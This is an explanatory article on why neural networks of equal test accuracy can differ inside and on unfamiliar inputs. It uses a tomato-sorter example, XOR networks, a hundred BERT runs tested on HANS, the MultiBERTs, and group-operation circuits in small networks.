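# Persistent Idiosyncrasy Among Equally Capable Neural Networks

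## What does it mean for equally capable networks to differ?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. For most tasks, many settings of the weights match the examples about equally well, so two networks can get the same score on a test and still work differently inside, or give different answers to questions that aren't on the test. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience disagree about how fundamental these differences are and whether they fade as networks become more capable.

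Idiosyncrasy is a difference between equally capable networks that the task does not require and that is more than a relabelling of their units. Two networks are equally capable when they score about the same on a given test or benchmark. A claim of equal capability needs to name the test, because networks that tie on one benchmark may score very differently on another.

### A tomato sorter, trained twice

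Suppose a grower wants a network that can tell from a photograph whether a tomato is ripe. She takes ten thousand photographs in her greenhouse, labels them, and sets a thousand aside. Her training program gives the network random initial weights, presents the other nine thousand photographs in random order, and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. This whole procedure is called a training run, or a run. A number called the seed determines the run's random choices. If the grower changes only the seed, she gets a second network with the same architecture and training photographs but different weights.

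The thousand photographs that she set aside come from the same greenhouse as the training photographs, so a test on them is in-distribution. Photographs from a market stall, or of a variety that stays green when ripe, come from a different source, so a test on them is out-of-distribution. Suppose both networks sort 970 of the thousand greenhouse photographs correctly. One may rely mostly on colour and the other on gloss. Because the red tomatoes in the greenhouse are also the glossy ones, the in-distribution test does not reveal this difference. On the green variety, the colour-based network mislabels most of the ripe fruit, while the gloss-based network is as accurate as before.

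### Five levels of difference

Answers on familiar inputs are the most visible level of difference, and networks with the same score can differ even here. Each of the grower's networks misses 30 of the thousand photographs. They may miss the same 30, or they may each miss a different 30 and so disagree on 60.

Answers on unfamiliar inputs are a separate matter, because the in-distribution score puts no direct limit on them.

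Networks can differ in their representations as well as their answers. A network's representations are the patterns of internal activations it produces for its inputs. A hidden layer produces a list of numbers for each photograph, which one can treat as a point in space. Researchers usually compare two networks' representations by checking whether photographs that are close together in one space are also close together in the other.

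A circuit is the components and connections that carry out a computation, such as the units that detect red patches and the weights that pass their activity to the "ripe" output. Two networks could group the photographs the same way but use different steps to do it.

The last level is style, which exists only where the output is open-ended. The tomato sorter has no style because it has only two possible outputs. A language model can correctly explain why tomatoes redden in many ways, so two equally accurate models may differ in vocabulary, length and layout.

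### Why swapping units does not count

Comparing two networks weight by weight would exaggerate their differences enormously. A very small network makes the reason plain. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)  
y = h₁ − 2h₂

This network solves the "exclusive or" task (XOR), in which the output y is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 if both inputs are 0 or both are 1. If we swap the hidden units, the unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) comes first, with its outgoing weight of −2, and the other unit comes second, with its outgoing weight of 1. This changes the stored list of weights, but the output is identical for every possible input because it is still the sum of the same two terms, added in a different order.

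The same holds for any hidden layer. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) gives the general form for a network W₂σ(W₁x) and a permutation matrix P, which reorders the units. W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) is the same function because PᵀP is the identity matrix. A layer of n units has n! orderings, or 3,628,800 for a layer of ten. This property is called permutation symmetry, and differences that reordering can undo do not count as idiosyncrasy.

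A second network solves XOR with the same number of units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)  
y = h₁ + h₂

It matches the earlier network on all four combinations of 0 and 1. But at the point (½, ½), the sum-based network outputs 1 and the difference-based network outputs 0, and no reordering turns one into the other. Such differences also arise in training. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that compute different functions.

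Some changes to a network do more than relabel its units but leave its function exactly the same. For example, one can double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, or replace the unit with two copies that each carry half the outgoing weight. Either change alters how much the unit counts when a researcher measures how similar two inputs look inside the network. Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects representations in only three ways, by adding, duplicating or scaling features, and that the room for such changes grows as the layer gets wider than the function needs. Networks with identical outputs on every input can have nearly unrelated patterns of similarity, while networks with different functions can have very similar ones. A mismatch between representations is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that two networks compute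 different functions.

### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the convergence view. It proposes that networks with different architectures, training objectives and kinds of data are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a tomato and a sentence about it are both projections of the same scene, and a network that models either well enough must pick up the structure behind it. The name refers to Plato's cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall. Bansal and colleagues had already described an "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, in which all well-performing networks represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds the claim that this shared representation reflects the world.

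Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. The most intuitive is that every task and every training example rules out some representations, so fewer survive a hundred tasks than survive ten. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations, whereas larger networks cover a wider range of functions and are more likely to reach it. But a larger network also has more ways to fit the same data, including needlessly complicated ones. Their third argument is that deep networks nonetheless tend toward simple fits, partly because of explicit penalties on large weights and partly because of the training process itself, and that this tendency grows stronger with size.

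The argument from many tasks is a version of what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle, which says that the harder the task, the smaller and less varied the set of networks that solve it. If every network that solves task A also solves task B, then A's solutions are a subset of B's, almost by definition. Whether the subset is also less varied depends on what makes A harder. An added requirement narrows the set of solutions only where the remaining solutions disagree. Adding the point (½, ½) to the XOR task eliminates one of the two networks above, but adding (½, 0) eliminates neither, because both output ½ there.

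Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. One theorem concerns two networks whose activations in two neighbouring layers match up to an affine map (a linear mixing plus a shift). Suppose the earlier layer has d units in one network, and the task requires any network of that architecture to use at least m nonlinear units there. Then, under conditions on how the units affect the next layer, at least a fraction m/d of that layer's units match individual units in the other network, up to rescaling. If the task requires 80 units out of 100, the theorem guarantees matches for at least 80 per cent of them, and this guarantee weakens as the task requires fewer units. Another theorem shows that in minimal networks, which have no redundant units, agreement at the final layer almost always implies agreement in the earlier layers.

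The argument depends heavily on networks being "minimal", because the leeway in Theiss and colleagues' account comes from spare units. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network with an enormous number of weights may still use most of the units in each layer, and they point to the continued gains from scaling as a sign that added capacity is useful. They leave it to experiments to determine how close to minimal networks actually are, and whether training steers weights toward the rare settings where the theorem fails.

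What the networks would converge to is less clear. Huh and colleagues work out one candidate for an idealised world of discrete events, in which every kind of observation corresponds one-to-one with the events. They consider networks that learn to distinguish observations occurring close together from observations drawn at random. The optimal network of this kind gives observations a and b a similarity equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

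log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This is the logarithm of how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If observation is one-to-one, it preserves these probabilities, so a network trained only on images and one trained only on text arrive at the same table of similarities. This is a strong assumption, because real photographs and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues concede that no image readily conveys a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have reached no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is. Even in the idealised case, a table of similarities determines a representation only up to rotation, so it does not determine which unit does what.

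Huh and colleagues also limit the claim to systems that perform many tasks, since a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. They describe the representations they compared as similar, not the same. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reach different conclusions about which aspects of measured similarity rise with scale.

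Evidence of persistent variety comes largely from recurrent networks, which feed their own activations back in at each time step. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) showed that networks with identical hyperparameters (settings such as size and learning rate) find qualitatively different solutions to the same task. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures that produce the same input-output relationship, and recommends repeated runs to separate robust mechanisms from accidents of a single run. Both papers study narrow tasks, where Cao and Yamins would expect variety anyway, so neither settles whether networks also vary on hard tasks.

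### Strong and weak universality

For circuits, the corresponding debate is about universality. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions. Strong universality is the claim that similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they share general principles or a family of solutions, but that which of those solutions a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary. Idiosyncratic circuits contradict only the strong claim. Chughtai and colleagues favour the weak claim, based on evidence from small networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rotations.

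More recently, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has used the terms differently, taking weak universality to mean shared algorithms and strong universality to mean shared internal representations. Two networks that build matching representations with different circuits can therefore meet the survey's definition of strong universality but not that of Chughtai and colleagues. Barez and colleagues consider weak universality better supported than strong universality. They note that if only the weak claim holds, even a complete account of how one network works may not apply to another.

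### What each side expects as capability grows

Believers in convergence and sceptics both expect networks to agree more on familiar inputs as their accuracy improves, because two networks that each err on a share e of the test items can disagree on at most 2e of them. They differ over the mistakes that remain. Believers expect these to fall more and more on the same items, beyond what the two accuracies alone would produce. Researchers call this excess agreement error consistency. Sceptics expect the mistakes to be scattered. For example, two networks that err independently on a tenth of the items are both wrong on only a hundredth.

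The argument from many tasks implies that networks trained from different seeds should differ less on unfamiliar inputs as training broadens, because broader training leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar and rules out solutions that only work near the training data. The XOR example counts against this, because a perfect score doesn't determine a network's answers between the tested points. A stronger network could likewise pass a harder test while its answers beyond the test depend on the seed as much as before.

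The Platonic hypothesis most directly predicts that representations grow more alike with scale. But wider layers also have more of the freedom that Theiss and colleagues describe, which makes representations less alike. Which effect is stronger may depend on training. Theiss and colleagues identify conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function removes this freedom, so a strong enough preference for small weights would favour convergence.

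Similar representations do not guarantee similar circuits. Under strong universality, circuits should match at any level of capability, and the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi would imply something close to this for minimal networks on hard tasks. If only weak universality holds, greater capability may shrink the set of circuits that work, but as long as two of them work equally well, the random seed can still determine which one a network learns.

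The arguments for convergence are weakest for style. They do apply to a base model, a language model that has only been pretrained, because a perfect predictor of a given body of text has just one correct set of probabilities to learn. Post-trained models are trained further to follow instructions and behave as assistants, and their style depends partly on the developer's taste in tone and format. Developers with similar tastes may produce similar-sounding models, and Huh and colleagues list researchers' shared preferences among the possible causes of convergence. Where tastes differ, testing for correct answers doesn't make the styles more alike, so two models could tie on every benchmark and still be easy to tell apart.

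## Do runs that differ only in their seed generalize alike, and why not?

The grower's two tomato sorters scored the same on greenhouse photographs but gave different answers on a green variety. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) makes a similar comparison among a hundred runs of BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018 and that was among the best at classifying sentences at the time. BERT is tiny by current standards, so the figures are of historical interest. But researchers have since found similar differences in newer networks, and the BERT runs show clearly how they arise.

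### A hundred runs of BERT

All hundred runs started from the same copy of BERT, already trained on a large body of text. McCoy, Min and Linzen added a small classifier and fine-tuned (further trained) the whole network for three passes through a set of labelled examples. The seed determined only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples, so the runs shared nearly all their initial weights.

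The task was natural language inference, in which the network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The training examples came from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs from several genres. In MNLI, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The pair "okay well i live in Carrollton" and "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral, since a resident may rent.

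Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on 9,815 further pairs from the same source, so the runs were equally capable by this in-distribution test. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1 per cent of the pairs. All hundred runs were right on 6,526 pairs and wrong on 526, and some of those 526 have doubtful labels.

The out-of-distribution test was HANS, which *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced to expose networks that judge entailment by word overlap. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A network can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the words still overlap but the hypothesis no longer follows,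 so only the first method gives the right answer. HANS also tests for two narrower rules, which answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause inside it. It has thirty sentence patterns with 1,000 pairs each, and the hypothesis follows in half of the patterns. The only possible answers are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

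The hundred runs scored differently on one group of HANS pairs, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise but does not follow from it. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that the runs correctly labelled as non-entailment.

| Sentence pattern | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
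| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

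Accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent across runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Even the best runs had not mastered the grammar. Three linguists who were new to HANS averaged 97 per cent on a sample of it, while no BERT run got more than 4 per cent of the passives right. All the runs also did badly on pairs that target the two narrower rules, scoring 1 to 14 per cent for unbroken stretches and 3 to 24 per cent for clauses. The seed affected how much a run relied on word overlap, but every run relied on it to some extent.

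The runs that scored higher on swaps must have distinguished at least some swaps from true entailments. If they had only answered "entailment" less often across the board, they would have lost accuracy on overlapping pairs where the hypothesis does follow, and every run scored between 93 and 98 per cent on those.

The variation also means that the original HANS results should be read as results for one run rather than for BERT in general. The BERT model in that paper scored 0 per cent on swaps and 39 per cent on conjunctions. Among the hundred later runs, scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on swaps and from 12 to 72 per cent on conjunctions. With another seed, the researchers might have reported that BERT handles swaps somewhat better than chance.

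Researchers had already seen similar variation on artificial tasks. In 2018, Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All of them scored above 99 per cent in distribution, but their accuracy on the most variable out-of-distribution test ranged from near zero to over 90 per cent. In such studies, however, researchers deliberately left out the training examples that would have shown which way to generalize, whereas MNLI was not designed to be ambiguous.

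### Is the spread only sampling noise?

On any finite test, some runs will score higher than others by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argued that luck accounts for nearly all the variation between ordinary training runs. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, and changed only the seed. The runs averaged 94.42 per cent, and the best beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test photographs in half. Runs that were really better should have done well on both halves, but the quarter of runs that scored best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points.

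The reason is that a run's errors on different photographs are nearly independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the runs classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If these events are unrelated, 0.362 × 0.607, or 22.0 per cent of the runs, should get both right, and 21.8 per cent did. Each run behaves as if it tossed a separate weighted coin for each photograph. If a share pᵢ of all runs gets item i wrong and the test has n items, the variance of the test score is then

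(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For CIFAR-10, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. After he removed the noise, the runs' true accuracies (their accuracies on an unlimited supply of similar photographs) had a standard deviation of about 0.033 points.

The same reasoning explains most of the spread on MNLI. Two BERT runs disagree on 6.9 per cent of the test pairs, so the noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.19 points. A hundred draws with that much noise would typically span about 0.9 points, and the actual scores spanned 1.2.

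Noise from the limited number of test pairs does not explain the spread on HANS. With 1,000 pairs per pattern and an accuracy near 50 per cent, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. For swaps, where the mean accuracy is 19 per cent, the limit is 1.2 points, which would put almost all of the runs between 15 and 23 per cent. The measured standard deviation is 17 points, about fourteen times as large.

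Jordan excludes out-of-distribution tests from his claim. He trained a larger network 1,000 times on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The standard deviation of the true accuracies was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. He says the reason for the larger spread is unknown.

Part of the answer may lie in one of his proofs, which shows that the variance of true accuracy equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two randomly chosen test items. Runs therefore differ in true accuracy only to the extent that a run's errors tend to occur together. On familiar photographs, errors have many unrelated causes and largely cancel out. On HANS swaps, a run that misjudges one pair will probably misjudge the next, because only the nouns and verbs change. The spread on HANS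 is much larger than the quarter of a point on ImageNet-Sketch partly because a HANS pattern repeats one construction a thousand times, while the drawings mix a thousand classes. The range from 0 to 66 per cent is a real difference in how the runs treat one construction, but a more varied out-of-distribution test would probably show a smaller difference in the overall score.

Jordan also exempts unstable training. When he fine-tuned the large version of BERT on a paraphrase task, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points across runs, compared with 0.21 for the smaller base version. Instability doesn't explain the HANS results either, because McCoy, Min and Linzen used the base version and none of their runs failed on MNLI.

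Runs with similar scores can also differ on familiar inputs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy was close to 85 per cent across seeds, but two runs gave different answers to about 5 per cent of the questions. Agreement between runs was 98 per cent on SST-2, where the network judges whether a film review is positive, and only 68 per cent on COPA, where it picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. The COPA runs also differed a good deal in accuracy, so they were not equally capable.

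### Why the training data leave the choice open

As with the two XOR networks, only examples on which two rules disagree can distinguish them. For their HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the overlap rule, because the words overlap and the premise entails the hypothesis. Another 261 contradict it, because the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow. The narrower rules have even fewer counterexamples. The unbroken-stretch rule has 1,274 supporting pairs and 72 contradicting ones, and the clause rule has 1,004 supporting and 58 contradicting.

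Even the 261 counterexamples are weak evidence for grammar. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 training examples, that a network with both shortcuts gets wrong and a network that follows the grammar gets right.

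The difference is too small to show up in the test score. If the 9,815 test pairs contain such cases in the same proportion, there are about three of them, and getting all three right adds 0.03 points, while the noise in the score is several times larger. The 128 pairs also have little effect on training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the total error on the training examples, because they contribute little to that total.

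Researchers call this underspecification, a term from work by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues. A training procedure is underspecified when the data and the test score leave open which of several solutions it will produce, and those solutions behave differently elsewhere. Training on the tomato photographs was underspecified because the red fruit was also the glossy fruit. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that D'Amour and colleagues found substantial differences between copies of the same architecture on several "stress tests" for language models.

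To check whether the training data were at fault, the HANS researchers retrained their networks with 30,000 extra pairs in the HANS patterns, equal to about 8 per cent of MNLI. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy moved from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. BERT could therefore learn to treat these sentences correctly without losing accuracy on MNLI, but MNLI alone had provided little training signal for doing so. BERT probably had the necessary grammatical information before fine-tuning, since Yoav Goldberg had shown in 2019 that the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects.

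This supports the argument from many tasks, but extra examples may replace one shortcut with another that is just as unreliable on closely related cases. In one version of the experiment, the extra data included passive sentences that do not entail their hypotheses but none that do. BERT then scored 0 per cent on the missing kind, plausibly because it had learned to answer "non-entailment" to every passive premise.

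The make-up of the data can matter as much as the number of counterexamples. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which urges researchers to study how training produces behaviour, describes work by Qin and colleagues (2024), who trained models on data of varying syntactic complexity. The composition of the data determined whether the models learned hierarchical rules, which follow the structure of a sentence, or surface shortcuts. Biderman and colleagues also report that random variation sorts runs into clusters with different behaviour near the point where an ability first emerges. Together, these findings suggest that the seed matters most for intermediate mixtures. Most seeds should lead to the same rule when the data clearly favour it, but small accidents of training can decide the outcome when the data are evenly balanced.

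Summers and Dinneen reported in 2021 that changing a single bit in a network's initial weights makes runs disagree as much as runs with different seeds do. Jordan replicated the result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Training amplifies slight differences, which helps explain why researchers have disagreed about whether the initial weights or the order of the data matter more.

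McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that runs would also be more alike if networks had a stronger built-in preference for one kind of rule, or if training sets covered more of the language. They point out that children hear very different samples of a language and still arrive at similar grammars. In the HANS experiments, a network called SPINN, which receives each sentence with its grammatical structure marked, did better on several patterns than two other networks trained on the same MNLI data.

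### Runs that settle in different basins

Training is usually pictured as moving downhill across a landscape, where each point is one setting of all the weights and the height is the error on the training data. Each run starts at its initial weights. A loss basin is a low region surrounded by higher ground. If several basins are equally deep, runs can end in different ones, because the training error doesn't favor one over another. McCoy, Min and Linzen explained their results this way, proposing that BERT's training landscape has many equally favorable low points, so the initial weights and the order of the examples decide where a run ends.

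A common test for separate basins is to mix the weights of two runs in varying proportions and measure the error along the way. The two XOR networks from the first section make a small example. Averaging their weights gives

y = ReLU(x₁) − ½ ReLU(x₂ − ½)

This network is right for (0, 0) and (1, 0), but it outputs −¼ for (0, 1), where the answer is 1, and ¾ for (1, 1), where the answer is 0. The midpoint between two perfect solutions is therefore wrong on half of the inputs. Swapping the hidden units of one network before averaging doesn't help, because the errors then fall on (1, 0) and (1, 1). The loss rises along the straight line between the two solutions, though a curved path might avoid the rise.

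According to Biderman and colleagues, Juneja and colleagues showed in 2023 that trained networks in different basins behave differently, with each cluster of runs that generalise alike lying in its own basin. Li and colleagues (2025) also link the clusters to different internal mechanisms. If that holds widely, the variation between seeds is more like a choice among a few solutions than a continuous scatter. The hundred BERT runs don't fit the simplest version of this picture, in which each run follows either the overlap rule or the grammar, because a run that gets 40 per cent of the swaps right follows neither consistently.

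Vision models fall into separate groups more clearly. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in an image are identical. The networks started from CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with captions. A vision transformer trained on pairs of random closed squiggles typically scored 99.6 per cent on new squiggles. It also scored more than 95 per cent on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, none of which were in this training. Four of the five seeds produced this result, but the fifth did much worse on all three unfamiliar kinds of image. A convolutional network trained on handwritten characters split in the same way, with three good seeds and two poor ones.

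Tartaglini and colleagues state that only the order of the training data was random in these runs, since the initial weights came from CLIP. The order alone apparently determined whether a network learned the general solution. Five seeds per setting are too few to estimate how often this happens, and no other combination of network and training set showed a gap on all three unfamiliar sets. But these two combinations also generalised best. A researcher who trained one network and got a poor seed could have concluded that the method didn't work.

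### Does training erase the starting point?

If training removed the influence of the initial weights, one source of difference between runs would fade. Das, Beneventano and colleagues studied this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), using image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the random initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured how much the final test accuracy depended on the factor. They call this dependence initialization memory.

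The effect of the initial weights' size depended on the training method. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small step to reduce the error after each batch, the smallest initial weights led to 85.0 per cent test accuracy and the largest to 58.6 per cent. All of these networks fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training data. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged. With Adam and related methods, which rescale the steps during training, the gap was only about 4 percentage points. A well-tuned version of gradient descent, with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, removed the gap and reached 94.2 per cent accuracy.

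The penalty's effect is easy to follow. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. Over many steps, whatever remains of the initial weights shrinks by a factor of roughly

exp(−λ Σ η)

The sum includes every step, so a long run with tiny steps may erase less of a network's memory of its initialization than a short run with large ones. Das and colleagues find that sums of this kind predict the loss of this memory better than the number of passes through the data does. Random variation between batches also helps erase it, and more so when the steps are large and the batches small.

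This is good evidence that ordinary, well-tuned training makes networks insensitive to the scale of their initial weights, but not that it makes different seeds generalise alike. Das and colleagues average the accuracy over ten seeds at each scale before comparing scales, which hides differences between seeds. They also test only on familiar images, where Jordan found almost no real variation in accuracy between seeds. Two runs could lose all trace of the scale of their initial weights and still settle in different basins. In Tartaglini and colleagues' experiment, the runs started with the same weights, so training had no initial difference to erase.

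### Repeating the pretraining

The hundred BERT runs shared one pretrained model, and McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that the runs would vary even more if pretraining were repeated too. Few researchers could afford to test this, because pretraining is the expensive stage. Most published studies of BERT therefore used a single pretrained copy, so it was unclear which of their findings applied to BERT in general rather than only to that copy.

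Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models, each pretrained from scratch for two million steps with its own initial weights and data order. For five of the models, they also released 28 snapshots of each, saved during training. On most standard language tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25. It was better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and worse at answering questions about a passage, which may reflect slight differences in the training set-up as well as chance.

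They also provide a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for both the choice of seed and the finite test set. It repeatedly samples the 25 models and the test items at random, allowing repeats in both, and computes the average score each time. The spread of these averages shows how much the score could have moved with other seeds and other items. Testing one model on more examples reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the items, so a researcher needs more runs to learn whether a result holds for the training procedure.

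Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) extended repeated pretraining with PolyPythias, a collection of runs with different seeds for Pythia, a family of text-generating language models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 safety-trained language models. They found that refusal patterns correlate at 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run and at 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds, with a similar gap at three model sizes.

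## Do networks that learn the same group operation learn the same circuit?

The hundred BERT runs handled grammar differently, but it is hard to say which solution each run reached because nobody can list every rule BERT might have learned. Small networks that learn group operations allow a stricter comparison, because mathematicians can list a family of solutions in advance. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how these networks compute their answers, then checked which of those solutions appeared under different seeds.

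### Groups, irreps and characters

A finite group is a finite set with a rule that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, where totals wrap round like days of the week, so 3 + 6 makes 9, which becomes 2. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 4. The numbers 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n form the cyclic group Cₙ.

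The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, S₅, in which combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. Here the order matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABCDE and then the second and third gives BCADE, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

One can replace the elements of a group with matrices, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element:

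ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

In addition modulo 7, a rotation of the plane by x/7 of a full turn can represent the number x. Rotating by 3/7 of a turn and then by 6/7 gives 9/7, which is the same as rotating by 2/7. The rotation can also be k times as large, with angle θ = 2πkx/7, where k is called the frequency. Its matrix has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). There are three different frequencies modulo 7, since k = 4 only repeats k = 3 in the opposite direction.

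An irreducible representation, or irrep, is a set of matrices of this kind that no change of coordinates can split into smaller working sets. S₅ has seven irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation, so it carries no information. The sign irrep assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard irrep comes from the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates. Shuffling doesn't change a vector whose coordinates are all equal, and removing that fixed direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices. Multiplying these by the sign gives the standard-sign irrep, also four-dimensional. Two others, 5d-a and 5d-b, have five dimensions, and the last has six.

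An irrep is faithful if it gives every element its own matrix. The sign irrep is unfaithful because 60 permutations share each of its two values. The standard irrep is faithful, so each of its matrices identifies a single permutation.

The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. A rotation by θ has character 2cos θ. In the standard irrep, the character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one, so it is 4 for the identity and 2 for a single swap. The identity always has the largest character, and in a faithful irrep no other element has the same character.

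### Adding by rotating

Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks use this last fact to find the right answer. Given two elements a and b, the network

1. converts them into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b),
2. multiplies the matrices, which gives ρ(ab), and
3. scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity and the score is at its maximum. These scores are the network's logits, which it converts into probabilities.

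For addition modulo 7, the score of answer c at frequency k is

2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

The table gives the scores for 3 + 6, where the right answer is 2.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.247 | −0.445 | −1.802 | −1 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.445 | −1.802 | 1.247 | −1 |
| 5 and 6 | −1.802 | 1.247 | −0.445 | −1 |

A network that uses only k = 1 and a network that uses only k = 2 both give 2 as the answer, and both score it at 2 and the runners-up at 1.247. But the runners-up are 1 and 3 in the first network and 5 and 6 in the second. The two networks agree on all 49 sums, so a test of accuracy can't distinguish them, but they would tend to make different mistakes if noise disturbed the scores. Reordering the hidden units doesn't turn one network into the other, so this difference is idiosyncrasy in the sense used here.

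A network can also use several frequencies and add up their scores. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but the runners-up differ between frequencies, so the right answer stands out more clearly in the total.

The multiplication in step 2 is awkward for ReLU units, which have no direct way to multiply two inputs. For the sign irrep, four units are enough. If s and t are the signs of a and b, each +1 or −1, then

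ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

Chughtai and colleagues found units of exactly these four types in their main network. They could not write out the multiplication of larger matrices as neatly, and they think the units only approximate it.

### Evidence from the main S₅ network

The main network has one hidden layer of 128 units. Chughtai and colleagues trained it on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs of permutations and tested it on the other 8,640. It memorized the training pairs early and got the test pairs right only much later, a delay researchers call grokking.

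The finished network's logits follow the characters of two irreps, sign and standard, and show no trace of the others. These two characters account for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits. The tables that convert permutations into the network's internal numbers could have used 120 dimensions but use only 17, with 16 for the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the hidden units, 119 work with the standard irrep, seven work with the sign irrep, and two never activate.

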